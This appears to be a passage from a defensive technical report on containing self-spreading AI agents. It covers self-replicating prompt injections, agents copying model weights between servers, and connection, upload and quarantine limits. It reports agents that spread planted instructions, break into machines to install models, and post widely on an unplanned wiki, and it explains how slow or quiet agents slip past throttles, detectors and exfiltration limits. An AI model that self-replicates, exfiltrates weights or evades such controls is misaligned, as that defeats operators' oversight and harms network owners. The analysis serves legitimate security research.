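The assumption that cleaned agents can be reinfected is probably too pessimistic for some populations. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and instructions that agents persuade one another to adopt. When the researchers warned the target agent about such messages, it often persuaded the infected agent to delete the instruction, and the cured agent sometimes saved a warning of its own. Immunity can therefore spread through the same channel as the infection, and the projection has no term for this.

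Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other traffic and watchful people would slow a real outbreak. Their 95% figure is best read as the result of an infection spreading through identical agents that message each other often and whose owners rarely check them.

### Warnings and sandboxes

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one paragraph warning an agent about self-spreading ideas made it almost immune, even to messages they had optimised to overcome the warning. Warnings were much less effective when Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of security advice from the OpenClaw community on four of their models. General advice to be cautious lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%, and the most specific advice, which told agents not to change their own configuration at a stranger's request, lowered it to 37%. If each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, the drop from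 65% to 37% would reduce the share of infected agents that must be cleaned each cycle to stop the spread from 76% to 65%.

The two teams used different models and warnings, and only Zhang and colleagues tested infected skills. Those skills still succeeded half the time against the most specific advice. The wording of the warnings may explain part of the difference in results, because the successful warning described self-spreading messages, while the OpenClaw advice covered untrusted content in general. Nobody seems to have tested the same warning against both kinds of attack.

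Limits outside the model did better, though operators could easily choose one that doesn't stop the instruction from spreading. Restricting which commands an agent may run completely stopped the harmful part of the instruction, but agents still saved the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose changes disappear when the session ends, cut the rates of harmful action, saving and passing on to zero, because the instruction could no longer reach the real configuration files.

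Sandboxes would also make cleaning easier. If operators cleaned half the infected agents per cycle, the equations imply that sandboxing half of all agents would end an outbreak with Kimi-K2.5, and sandboxing 76% would end one with MiniMax-M2.5. Few operators seem to use sandboxes now. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, and none enabled the sandbox. However, only 14 of the published files came from active deployments, and people who publish their settings may not be typical.

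### Signs of spread among deployed agents

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models were vulnerable to self-replicating prompt injections. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that the company discovered the injections in June, while using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's examples, the vulnerable models were based on GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and the instructions spread through emails, files and Slack.

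The attacker had self-copying as an explicit goal, so the result doesn't suggest that such instructions arise by accident. OpenAI knew of no real attack and had seen the injections only in its training environments. It now includes them in training and expects later models to resist them better. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that outside commentators advise companies to also limit which agents can write and send things.

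Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading instructions on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found several attempts but no evidence that any had been very successful. Their experiments help to explain why. When two agents talked directly, a newly infected agent typically passed the instruction on in about half of its encounters, enough for an outbreak if each agent met more than two others. The same methods failed on a local imitation of Moltbook. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, unrelated posts diluted the instruction, and reposts weakened it further. Only a hybrid method had moderate success. It got agents to run a script that rewrote their configuration directly.

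Susceptibility also varied and was hard to predict from a model's general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents with no task were easier to infect than busy ones, which often failed to pass the instruction on.

Agents may also communicate through channels nobody planned. Researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German software wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). An operator who counted only an agent's approved contacts would have set k too low, although this case did not involve a self-copying instruction.

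## Limiting connections and outgoing data

Some defences let an infected machine keep running but restrict what it can send. A limit on new connections reduces how many other machines it can attack per hour. A limit on outgoing data lengthens the generation time if the agent has to send its own weights to each victim. Neither limit depends on recognising a particular attack, so inventing a new attack doesn't help an agent get past them.

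### The virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson proposed slowing down only a computer's connections to machines it has not contacted recently. This would slow an infected computer more than a healthy one, because an infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one makes connections more slowly and often to machines it has contacted recently.

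Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned the idea into a program for Linux. It works as follows:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines. Connections to machines on the list go through at once. If the list has a free place, a connection to a new machine also goes through, and that machine joins the list.
2. Every other connection attempt waits in a delay queue.
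3. Once a second, the throttle releases the attempt at the front of the queue, along with any others for the same destination. That destination replaces the oldest entry on the list.
4. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle drops the oldest entry, which makes room for one new contact.
5. If the queue reaches 100 attempts, the throttle blocks all further connections from the machine.

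Because the throttle delays connections before it blocks any, an occasional mistake costs the user a second or two.

A worm that tries c new addresses per second adds about c − 1 attempts to the queue each second, so the throttle cuts it off after roughly 100/(c − 1) seconds. Code Red tried six addresses per second, so it would be cut off after 20 seconds, and about 25 attempts would get out before then. Only one in 12,000 random addresses belonged to a susceptible machine, so R, the average number of machines each infected machine infects, would be about 0.002.

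The measured times mostly fit this formula. A test worm trying 20 addresses per second lasted 5.4 seconds, close to the predicted 5.3. Nimda lasted only a quarter of a second and made one connection. Twycross and Williamson give its rate as 120 attempts per second in one place and about 200 in another, but at either rate the queue should have taken at least half a second to fill. Nimda probably filled it sooner by sending its first attempts in a burst.

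The throttle seemed to have little effect on normal use. Researchers who installed it on their own machines reported no slowdown. Twycross and Williamson also ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network through a simulated throttle. Most of it passed without delay, and none of the legitimate traffic triggered the block. These results were preliminary and came from the throttle's developers.

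Weaver, Staniford and Paxson independently tested a throttle with a list of eight machines in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (2004). They applied it to 72 minutes of outgoing traffic from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had about 6,000 computers. Three servers that looked up internet addresses for other machines built up queues of 3,400 to 11,400 connection attempts. A busy mail server's queue reached 23, and those of four ordinary machines reached 15 to 19, enough for their users to notice. The throttle therefore suits personal computers, but some servers need an exemption.

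A worm that infects a server exempt from connection limits can spread from it without restriction. This matters for AI agents because many of the machines that can run a capable model are servers. But a server that runs a model for users mainly answers incoming requests, so it could probably work under a stricter limit than an office PC.

### Worms that stay below the limit

A worm that contacts fewer than one new machine per second never fills the queue. At just under that rate, each machine infected with Code Red would have infected 0.3 others per hour, and the number of infected machines would have doubled every 2.3 hours instead of every 23 minutes.

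A worm can find victims much faster by searching nearby addresses. Weaver and colleagues considered an organisation with 256 vulnerable machines among 65,536 addresses. If a worm directs half its tries at the organisation's addresses, it finds a victim about once in 512 tries. At one try per second, each copy finds a victim every 8.5 minutes, and the worm infects the whole organisation in under two hours. Their own design therefore aimed for a limit of one try per minute, which increases the time between victims from 8.5 minutes to 8.5 hours and gives people time to notice.

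They also warned that a sophisticated worm could detect such limits on a network and probably work out the settings. In 2004, a worm's author would have had to program this ability in advance. An AI agent that notices its connections slowing down might work out the limits for itself, so defenders should choose limits that still help when the agent knows them.

### A cap on total contacts

A machine limited to one new contact per second can still make 2.6 million in a month. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) proposed limiting the total number of new contacts instead of the rate.

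Let p be the chance that trying one new address produces a new infection, and let M be the number of different addresses that a machine may try before someone checks it. An infected machine then causes Mp infections on average, so

R = Mp

Early in an outbreak, each infected machine produces a random number of new infections independently of the others. Mathematicians call this a branching process, and it is certain to die out only if the average number is no more than 1. The condition for containing the worm is therefore

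M ≤ 1/p

Code Red had about 360,000 susceptible machines among 2³² addresses, so p is about 0.000084 and the largest safe cap is 11,930 addresses. For Slammer, with an assumed 120,000 susceptible machines, the cap is 35,791 addresses.

The condition doesn't depend on the worm's speed. A slow worm takes longer than a fast one to use up its allowance, but it doesn't find more victims.

The cap also determines how large an outbreak grows before it dies out. Starting from I₀ infected machines, the average total is

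I₀/(1 − Mp)

With ten initial infections and a cap of 10,000, Code Red would have infected about 60 machines in all. The total varies widely by chance, but it stayed below 150 in about 95% of 1,000 simulated outbreaks. With a cap of 5,000, that 95% bound falls from 150 machines to 27.

A monthly cap on the number of different addresses a machine can contact would affect few ordinary machines. Sellke and colleagues examined 30 days of connections from 1,645 computers at the Berkeley laboratory and found that 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses. The busiest contacted about 4,000, so a cap of 5,000 per month would have stopped none of them.

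The method depends on thorough checks. When a machine reaches its cap, or when the month ends, someone has to make sure it is clean before resetting its counter. An infection the check misses gets a new allowance. With a cap of 5,000, Code Red's R is 0.42 for one month, but if checks missed every infection for three months, R would rise to 1.26.

### When the worm chooses its targets well

The safe cap is so generous for Code Red because the worm wasted nearly all of its tries. As p rises, the cap shrinks:

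| How the worm finds targets | Safe cap (1/p) |
|---|---|
| Random internet addresses (Code Red) | 11,930 |
| Random addresses inside Weaver and colleagues' example organisation | 256 |
| Prepared list with 10 to 20% of entries vulnerable | 5 to 10 |
| List of web servers, attacked through a new flaw | 4 |
| Search of the Toronto test network | 1 |

The last row uses the Toronto worm's average of 20.4 infections among 33 machines, which gives 1.6 contacts per infection. Every machine on that network had at least one weakness, so a real network would allow a higher cap. Even so, the table shows how hard it is to set a cap that contains a selective worm and leaves computers usable. A monthly cap of 100 contacts would have affected only about 3% of the Berkeley computers, but it contains a worm only if fewer than one contact in a hundred leads to an infection. A cap of four would make most computers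 useless.

The cap also doesn't limit a persistent agent's repeated attempts on one address, because it counts only different addresses. The virus throttle has the same gap, because it allows any number of connections to the machines on its list. An agent can therefore spend hours attacking one of them without delay.

Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2008) later extended their model to worms that target some addresses more often than others. Modeling this targeting better can make the cap more accurate, but a small cap would still be impractical.

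Defenders can lower the chance that a connection attempt reaches a vulnerable computer. Weaver and colleagues suggested scattering an organisation's computers at random across a large block of private addresses. With 65,536 computers among 16.8 million addresses, an agent trying addresses at random would find a computer once in 256 tries on average, even if every computer were vulnerable. But an agent that can read other computers' addresses from files on an infected machine doesn't have to search for them.

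Connection limits are more useful against an agent that has to find rare machines on the open internet. If 10,000 suitable servers were scattered among all 4.3 billion addresses, as in the earlier illustration, an agent limited to trying one address per second would take about five days on average to find each one. If each attack then took 54 minutes and succeeded 33% of the time, the agent's doubling time would be more than ten days, compared with 2.6 hours for an agent scanning at Witty's average rate. However, the limit would have to apply on the infected servers, and an agent with a ready-made list of targets would avoid the delay.

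### How many machines need the limits

A throttle protects other machines from the one it runs on, which can still catch the worm but passes on almost nothing. If a share f of machines have throttles that work perfectly, the reproduction number falls from R to (1 − f)R. The outbreak dies out only if f is more than 1 − 1/R, which is 80% of machines when R is 5 and 94% when R is 16, the starting value in Zou and colleagues' model of Code Red.

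Twycross and Williamson tested partial deployment of throttles by releasing Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable Windows machines, repeating each test ten times. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. With throttles on three quarters, the worm reached only about half of the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread.

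Nobody cleaned infected machines during the test, so a single unthrottled machine could keep attacking indefinitely. Partial deployment of throttling should work better on a network where people also remove infections. In the test, it reduced the worm's traffic more than it reduced infections. Traffic fell by more than half with half of the machines throttled, and to about a tenth with three quarters throttled.

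Where the limits are placed also matters. Models and simulations suggest that limits on individual computers or on the routers at the edge of each network slow a worm only in proportion to the number installed. Limits in the internet's backbone are much more effective because one router covers many computers without their owners having to install anything. They can slow a worm about as much as limits on every computer they cover, but they don't affect an agent moving between computers in the same office.

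Weaver and colleagues argued that connection limits on an organisation's internal network have to cover every machine, because one infected machine without limits, trying ten addresses per second, can work through 65,536 addresses in under two hours. They also wanted the limits in network switches, because a worm that controls a computer can turn off protective software running on it. Air and colleagues' agents normally gained full control of a machine before copying themselves to it, so defenders should assume that an AI agent could turn off any limits set by software on that machine.

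Moving the limit into the network can make it less precise. Sellke and colleagues noted that an edge router could enforce one combined cap for all the computers behind it. One infected computer that makes 5,000 contacts would then count the same as 50 healthy ones that make 100 each, unless the router also counted each computer's contacts separately.

Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2005) compared ways of deciding which connections to limit. Limits based on DNS lookups, which translate names such as a website's into numerical addresses, made substantially fewer errors than limits based on other traffic statistics. People usually connect by name, while a scanning worm tries numerical addresses without looking anything up. An AI agent that connects to a server by name would resemble a person, so DNS-based limits may be less accurate against such agents than against scanning worms.

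### Keeping weights inside an AI company

Because a model's weights are so large, a limit on the volume of outgoing data can stop an agent from sending them to one outside machine, which connection limits can't do. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made this argument in 2024. A thief can copy emails or source code with little traffic, but copying a large model takes hundreds of gigabytes.

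The guarantee comes from simple arithmetic. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. If a thief or an escaping agent can use the whole allowance, removing the weights takes

file size/daily allowance

| Model file | 1 GB a day | 10 GB a day | 100 GB a day | 1 TB a day |
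|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 14 days | 1.4 days | 3 hours | 19 minutes |
| 27B at 16 bits (54 GB) | 54 days | 5 days | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Palisade's larger model (119 GB) | 4 months | 12 days | 29 hours | 3 hours |
| A 1 TB model | 2.7 years | 100 days | 10 days | 1 day |

A company's upload limit must be high enough to let it send customers the model's answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* assumes that a company's normal output is roughly the same size as its best model's weights. If the output is one terabyte a day and the weights are one terabyte, the limit delays theft by one day.

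The one-day estimate assumes the thief uses the whole allowance, but then every customer's request would fail and the company would notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance, which customers weren't using, would need ten days. The company therefore gains most by keeping the limit close to its normal traffic, with some room for busy periods.

The limit also has to cover the total data leaving the site. One reader of the Redwood post calculated that leaking 128 bytes in each of a billion user sessions per month would get a 0.64-terabyte model out in five and a half months. No limit on individual sessions would catch this, but the leaked data would still count towards the total.

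In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in *Activating ASL3 protections*, among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. These controls on outgoing traffic limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. The announcement gives no figure for the limits. In the accompanying report, Anthropic said that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

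To meet Anthropic's goal, the amount of data a thief can send out per day must be less than the model's file size divided by the number of days detection takes. Mandiant reports a median of ten days for detecting intrusions, which puts the limit at 100 gigabytes per day for a one-terabyte model and 12 gigabytes per day for the larger of Palisade's models. An alarm on outgoing traffic should detect a theft much sooner than that, which would allow a higher limit.

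Later proposals add checks on what the outgoing data contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) names Anthropic as a company that limits outgoing data, and recommends adding a "one-in-one-out" rule, which requires every message that leaves a server running the model to answer a request from outside. An agent on that server couldn't then open its own connections. It would need an outside accomplice to send requests, and the company could look for that accomplice among its customers.

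Compression can help both a company and anyone stealing its model, but text compresses better than weights, so a company can compress its answers and lower the limit without cutting off customers. If its text shrank to a tenth of its size, a daily allowance of one terabyte could fall to 100 gigabytes, and removing a one-terabyte model would take at least ten days instead of one. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable models send only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user. The weaker model would have a looser limit, and the most valuable weights would have the strictest one.

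A thief may also compress the weights before sending them. Compressing a file to a quarter of its size would cut every delay in the table to a quarter, so a company should base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also considers making weights harder to compress as a defence alongside egress limits.

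*Text compression can help secure model weights* explains that limits on outgoing data make a theft take days or weeks, when it would otherwise finish before anyone could react. Monitoring and a quick response are still needed to stop it. Even if an adversary seized the building, the limit could give the owner time to recover the hardware.

### Data limits on infected machines

The same kind of limit can slow an agent that is already spreading between other people's servers. Suppose each server may send A gigabytes per day to outside machines, stays infected for L days on average, and has to send a file of W gigabytes to make each new copy. Then

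R ≤ AL/W

With a 54-gigabyte model and ten days of infection, R stays below 1 if the outgoing data allowance A is less than 5.4 gigabytes per day. If people remove infections within one day, the allowance can be ten times as large. For a compressed 13.5-gigabyte version of the model, both limits are a quarter as large. Unlike the cap on contacts, this bound doesn't weaken when the agent chooses its targets well, because each copy still has to send the file even if every attack succeeds.

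The bound fails if the new machine downloads an open-weight model from a public site, as happened in some of Palisade's runs. Limiting the new machine's incoming data would slow the download. Alternatively, an organisation could let servers fetch models only from an internal store that it controls. Neither restriction would disrupt work on most office computers, but research servers regularly download large models.

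The Toronto worm shows another way around the bound, because its copies on weak machines used a model running elsewhere. Using a remote model takes little data, so limits on data volume would barely affect these copies. The limits could still slow the growth in the number of machines that run a model.

Limits at an organisation's edge also miss transfers between machines inside it. Once one server in a cluster holds the weights, the agent can copy them to the other servers at the full speed of the internal network. Volume limits offer even less protection against the self-spreading instructions described in the previous section, since a prompt is only a few kilobytes long.

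### An agent that makes few connections

Throttling depends on a spreading virus producing traffic that differs significantly from normal traffic, as Williamson and Parry noted in *Virus throttling for instant messaging*. An agent that attacks one well-chosen server every 54 minutes doesn't produce such traffic. The virus throttle would allow more than 3,200 new contacts in that time. Tightening the limit a thousandfold, to about three contacts per 54 minutes, would still allow the attack and would stop a great deal of ordinary work.

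Limiting which connections a machine may open is more reliable than limiting how many. If a model server may only answer requests, an agent on it can't attack anything through a new outgoing connection, however clever the agent is. This is the one-in-one-out rule without the data limit, and it would suit many of the servers an AI agent most needs. The rule would have to cover connections inside the organisation too, and the network would have to enforce it, since the agent may control the server's own settings. Machines that need wide access to others, such as those that administrators use, can't follow the rule and would be the most valuable for an agent to capture.

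A limit on new contacts can still help when agents spread instructions through ordinary-looking messages, because operators then have to clean fewer infected agents to end an outbreak. But the limit would also have to count conversations with existing contacts, because an infected agent can pass the instruction to them too.

AI companies limit how many requests a customer may send to a model. These limits can restrain an agent that runs on a company's closed model, since each step the agent takes is a request that the company can delay, refuse or trace to an account. They don't affect a worm that runs an open-weight model on its victims' processors, because no AI company receives its requests. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* calls such central controls "structurally irrelevant" for this reason.

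In a mixed case from Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a machine and installed a Qwen model there. Anthropic could have cut off Opus at any point before the installation finished. Once the Qwen copy was running, it needed nothing further from Anthropic, and the company would have had no control over any machines it went on to infect.

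## Detecting and isolating infected machines automatically

Connection limits do little against an agent that attacks one well-chosen server an hour, so defenders also have to find infected machines and isolate them. Doing this faster raises the removal rate g. The speed they need depends on how quickly the outbreak grows.

### Reaction time

The same delay costs very different amounts in different outbreaks. These are the numbers of doublings that fit into ten minutes and into a day:

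| Outbreak | Doubling time | Doublings in 10 minutes | Doublings in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 71 | out of targets |
| Code Red | 23 to 37 minutes | 0.3 to 0.4 | 39 to 63 |
| AI agent, 33% success | 1.9 hours | 0.09 | 13 |
| AI agent, 6% success | 10 hours | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Toronto worm | 38 hours | 0.004 | 0.6 |

Slammer needed only about 16 doublings to reach every vulnerable machine, so a ten-minute response would have come too late. Researchers at the time therefore wanted automatic systems. Chen and Heidemann, for example, wanted routers to detect and react to worm traffic within seconds. Against the AI agents in the table, a ten-minute delay hardly matters, and even a one-day delay may be acceptable.

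Slower spread helps defenders only after they notice an outbreak, while they decide what to do. If an alarm goes off after sensors have recorded 100 attacks, a slow worm takes longer to trigger it but will have infected about as many machines by then as a fast one. If the defenders then take a day to decide, an agent whose copies double every 38 hours grows by about half, while one whose copies double every 1.9 hours could grow 6,000-fold. If nobody notices for ten days, the median that Mandiant reports for intrusions, even the slower agent grows 80-fold.

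The Toronto worm spread even more slowly than its doubling time suggests. According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, the number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first and reached half the network after about five days. On that network, each day of delay meant about three more infected machines.

### Blocking addresses and filtering content

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues worked out how quickly any containment system would have to react. They argued for containment because recognising a worm is much easier than understanding the flaw it exploits and writing a patch.

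Researchers simulated two methods of containing a worm. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines known to be infected. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains a signature, a pattern of bytes typical of the worm. The reaction time runs from an infection until the block takes effect, including the time needed to notify all participants.

Moore and colleagues counted a worm as contained if it infected no more than 1% of vulnerable machines within 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks. They chose this strict standard because chance early in an outbreak affects how far a worm spreads. After four hours without any defence, a worm like Code Red had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but it could infect 80% in an unlucky case.

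To contain that worm, address blocking had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection. Content filtering had to start within two hours of the first one. The two limits follow from the basic equations. With 360,000 targets and ten tries per second, an infected machine finds a new victim about every 20 minutes. If defenders block each machine after a time τ, then

R = bτ

and the outbreak dies out only if τ is less than 1/b. A content filter doesn't shorten any machine's infection until the signature arrives, but then it stops the spread everywhere at once. The time available is therefore however long the worm takes to grow from its starting size I₀ to the largest outbreak the defender will accept, I₁:

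τ = ln(I₁/I₀)/b

A filter can contain much faster worms if it starts earlier. To limit infections to 10% of targets when a worm made 100 tries per second, filtering had to start within 18 minutes, and blocking within 3 minutes. At 1,000 tries per second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes.

Moore and colleagues also write that with any reaction time above 20 minutes, address blocking would let the worm eventually infect every vulnerable machine. That seems too pessimistic, because blocked machines stay blocked, so the active copies can all be blocked before the worm reaches every target. The usual formula for the final size of such an outbreak gives 58% infected with a 30-minute reaction time and 94% with an hour.

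For AI agents, the blocking limits are the removal times already calculated from the doubling-time estimates. The filtering limits assume that the outbreak starts with one infected machine and that the defender wants to stop it at 100.

| Outbreak | Block each machine within | Start filtering within |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, as simulated | 20 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| AI agent, 33% success | 2.7 hours | 13 hours |
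| AI agent, 6% success | 15 hours | 2.9 days |
| Toronto worm | 55 hours | 10.5 days |

These are averages, so a careful defender would aim for less.

### How much of the internet must take part

Those limits assume that every machine on the internet is protected. To test partial protection, Moore and colleagues mapped the machines that Code Red had infected onto the 2001 internet, which consisted of about 11,600 separately run networks. They then placed content filters with a two-hour reaction time on only some of these networks.

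Filters at the edge of customer networks worked badly. Even with 75% of networks taking part, the worm could reach more than a quarter of its targets in a day. Filters at the largest internet providers worked much better, because these providers also carry traffic between other networks. Filters at the 40 largest could hold infections below 5%.

Small gaps in filtering can let a fast worm spread widely. When a worm made 100 infection attempts per second, filtering by the 100 largest providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, even with a reaction time of under a second. About 1% of the routes between vulnerable machines bypassed those providers. If these routes were spread evenly, a worm confined to them would still double its infections about every two hours.

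An AI agent that normally doubles every 1.9 hours would take about a week to double through the same gap in coverage. Incomplete coverage therefore matters less against a slow agent, provided the filter can detect the agent. But encryption now hides the content of most internet traffic from providers, so an organisation would have to do much of this filtering inside its own network.

### Quarantine on suspicion

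A fast worm can spread to many other machines before anyone confirms that the first one is infected. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, proposed isolating a machine as soon as it looks suspicious and releasing it after a short, fixed time, even if no one has checked it. They called the principle "assume guilty before proven innocent". Where possible, the system blocks only the type of connection that triggered the alarm, so the machine's other work can continue.

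Let a be the rate at which an infected machine sets off alarms, f the rate of false alarms for a healthy machine, and Q the length of a quarantine. At any moment, a share aQ/(1 + aQ) of infected machines and a share fQ/(1 + fQ) of healthy ones are in quarantine. A machine in quarantine can neither infect others nor catch the worm, so the infection rate falls from b to

b/((1 + aQ)(1 + fQ))

Zou and colleagues tested this on a simulated worm like Slammer. The system caught an infected machine after five seconds on average and isolated it for ten, so 1 + aQ was 3 and the worm spread at a third of its normal rate. By their equations, the time it took to infect half of its targets rose from about two minutes to more than six. Each healthy machine had two false alarms a day, so it spent 20 seconds a day in isolation.

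Quarantining machines on suspicion mainly delays a worm's spread. In another simulation, simulated staff removed infected machines after 100 seconds on average, faster than any real team could. Quarantine lowered R, the average number of machines each infected machine goes on to infect, from 7 to about 2.5, so the worm still spread.

The trade-off is worse against a slow agent. If the system needs two hours to catch the agent, it has to hold each suspected machine for four hours to get the same threefold slowdown. A healthy machine with two false alarms a day would spend a quarter of its time in quarantine. Reducing that to 1% would require limiting false alarms to about one per healthy machine every 16 days.

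On the other hand, four hours, unlike ten seconds, is long enough for someone to check the machine. But in an organisation with 10,000 machines, one false alarm per machine every 16 days would still mean about 600 checks a day. Most of these checks would have to be automatic too, or the detector would have to be much more accurate.

### Counting failed connections

One way to detect a worm is to look for failed connections. A worm that guesses addresses often tries machines that don't exist or don't offer the service it attacks, while most connections people make succeed.

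*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) turned this difference into a test called the threshold random walk. Each outside source starts with a score of 1, which changes whenever the source tries an address for the first time. The researchers assumed that 80% of a harmless source's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. A failure is then four times as likely to come from a scanner, so it multiplies the score by 4, while a success divides it by 4.

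The targets were to catch 99% of scanners and wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless sources. To meet them, the test flags a source when its score reaches 99 and clears it when the score falls to 1/99. Four failed attempts in a row bring the score to 256, which is enough to flag the source.

On a day of traffic at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing detector had found. It needed four attempts on average, while the existing detector waited until a source had tried 20 addresses. It also flagged 27 of 32 sources infected with known web worms. The other five had tried too few addresses for the test to classify them. Of 2,811 apparently harmless sources, it wrongly flagged 33. Most of these were web crawlers, which follow broken links, or proxies, which pass on requests from many users.

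The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain because nobody knew for certain which of the remaining sources were harmless. The researchers sorted them by their share of failed connections, which is also what the test measures, and they admit that this argument is "nearly circular".

The test counts connection attempts regardless of their rate, so it can catch a scanner that spreads them over hours. This makes it more useful than a rate limit against a slow agent that guesses addresses. It doesn't cover scans shared among many sources or repeated attacks on a single machine. It also fails if the agent already knows which machines exist, because most of its connections then succeed.

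Later work adapted the method. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) combined it with connection limits to find and quarantine infected machines. A version in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) looks for unusually frequent connections to new destinations, which suits fast worms better than slow agents. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot) dealt with networks where machines and services come and go, which can make ordinary connections fail more often.

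An organisation that watches only its own addresses also learns little about an outbreak elsewhere. Rohloff and Basar proved that such monitoring can't quickly detect the worldwide spread of a randomly scanning worm without many false alarms, even under ideal conditions.

Some practical evidence suggests that automatic blocking works. The Berkeley laboratory had blocked outside scanners automatically for years, and staff learned of mistakes mainly through complaints to the help desk. Jung and colleagues report that attackers usually broke into a local machine within hours when the blocking failed, compared with days to weeks when it was working. However, blocking an outside machine causes little disruption compared with isolating one of the organisation's own servers.

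### Signatures and attacks written afresh

Content filters need a signature, and people take hours or days to write one. Two research systems from 2004, EarlyBird and Autograph, produced signatures automatically. EarlyBird looked for byte strings that recurred in traffic between many senders and receivers. Autograph first picked out traffic from sources that seemed to be scanning, then looked for byte strings that this traffic had in common. Neither system needed prior information about the worm, but both depended on its copies sending much the same bytes.

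An AI worm can write different code for each target, and it may send no attack code at all to a machine it logs in to with a stolen password. Checking for signatures of well-known hacking tools wouldn't solve this problem, because the Toronto worm succeeded about as often without a standard attack toolkit as with one.

Moore and colleagues anticipated the result in a footnote on worms that keep changing their code. In the extreme case, every infected machine needs its own signature, and content filtering works no better than address blocking. For an agent with 54-minute hops and a 33% success rate, the defender's time limit would then fall from 13 hours after the first infection to 2.7 hours after each infection.

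Signatures would probably still catch some infections. An agent that has found a working attack has good reason to reuse it on similar machines, so an organisation with hundreds of identical PCs would see the same bytes many times. The harness and weights also stay much the same from copy to copy. File-transfer tools usually encrypt what they send, so a network filter can't read these files, but a disk search might find them. A list of the machines that are supposed to hold a language model would make the search more useful.

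### Spread before the first symptom

Doctors face the same difficulty when a patient infects others before falling ill. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, studied two simple measures: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. Whether these measures work depends on R and on how much of the spread happens before symptoms or without any. SARS and smallpox are easier to control this way than pandemic influenza and HIV, even though smallpox spreads more readily than HIV.

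For a computer, a symptom is anything a detector can recognise. Let θ be the share of a machine's infections that happen before its first symptom, and let e be the share of later infections that isolation prevents. Isolation then reduces the reproduction number from R to

R(1 − e(1 − θ))

If isolation is immediate and complete (e = 1), this is simply Rθ.

This example compares a noisy agent with a quiet one. Both succeed in 33% of attempts and would stay on a machine for ten days if nobody found them. The timings are invented.

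| | Noisy agent | Quiet agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | one every 54 minutes | one a day |
| R without detection | 88 | 3.3 |
| Isolated after | 2 hours | 5 days |
| Share of spread before isolation (θ) | 0.8% | 50% |
| R with isolation | 0.7 | 1.65 |

The noisy agent dies out, but the quiet one doubles about every five days. To stop it, defenders have to bring θ below 30%, which means finding each infected machine within three days.

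That assumes they find every machine. If they miss one in five (e = 80%), they have to find the other four within about 1.3 days. If they miss more than about 30%, no detection speed is enough, because the missed machines alone keep R above 1.

Tracing contacts can make up for late detection. Suppose that whenever defenders find an infected machine, they check its connection records and catch half of the machines it has infected before they infect others. The quiet agent's R then falls from 1.65 to about 0.8. The agent's slowness gives defenders time to do this, since a new copy takes three days on average to infect its first victim. Tracing is also easier than in medicine if the network records which machines connected to each other and keeps those records where the agent can't change them.

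### What an AI worm can hardly hide

An agent can change its attack methods more easily than it can operate without a model. The most useful signs for detection are therefore traces of the agent moving a model, running it, or using someone else's, including failed attempts to do so.

- *Large transfers.* A transfer of 13.5 gigabytes or more from one office PC to another is unusual. A download of the same size from a public site is much less so.
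- *Sustained processor load.* A model that plans attacks keeps a graphics processor busy for hours and fills much of its memory. This stands out on a workstation at night but not on a server that runs models all day.
- *Calls from weak devices.* The Toronto worm made hundreds of model calls for each target, even from devices too weak to run a model themselves. A camera or printer has no obvious reason to exchange that much text with a workstation.
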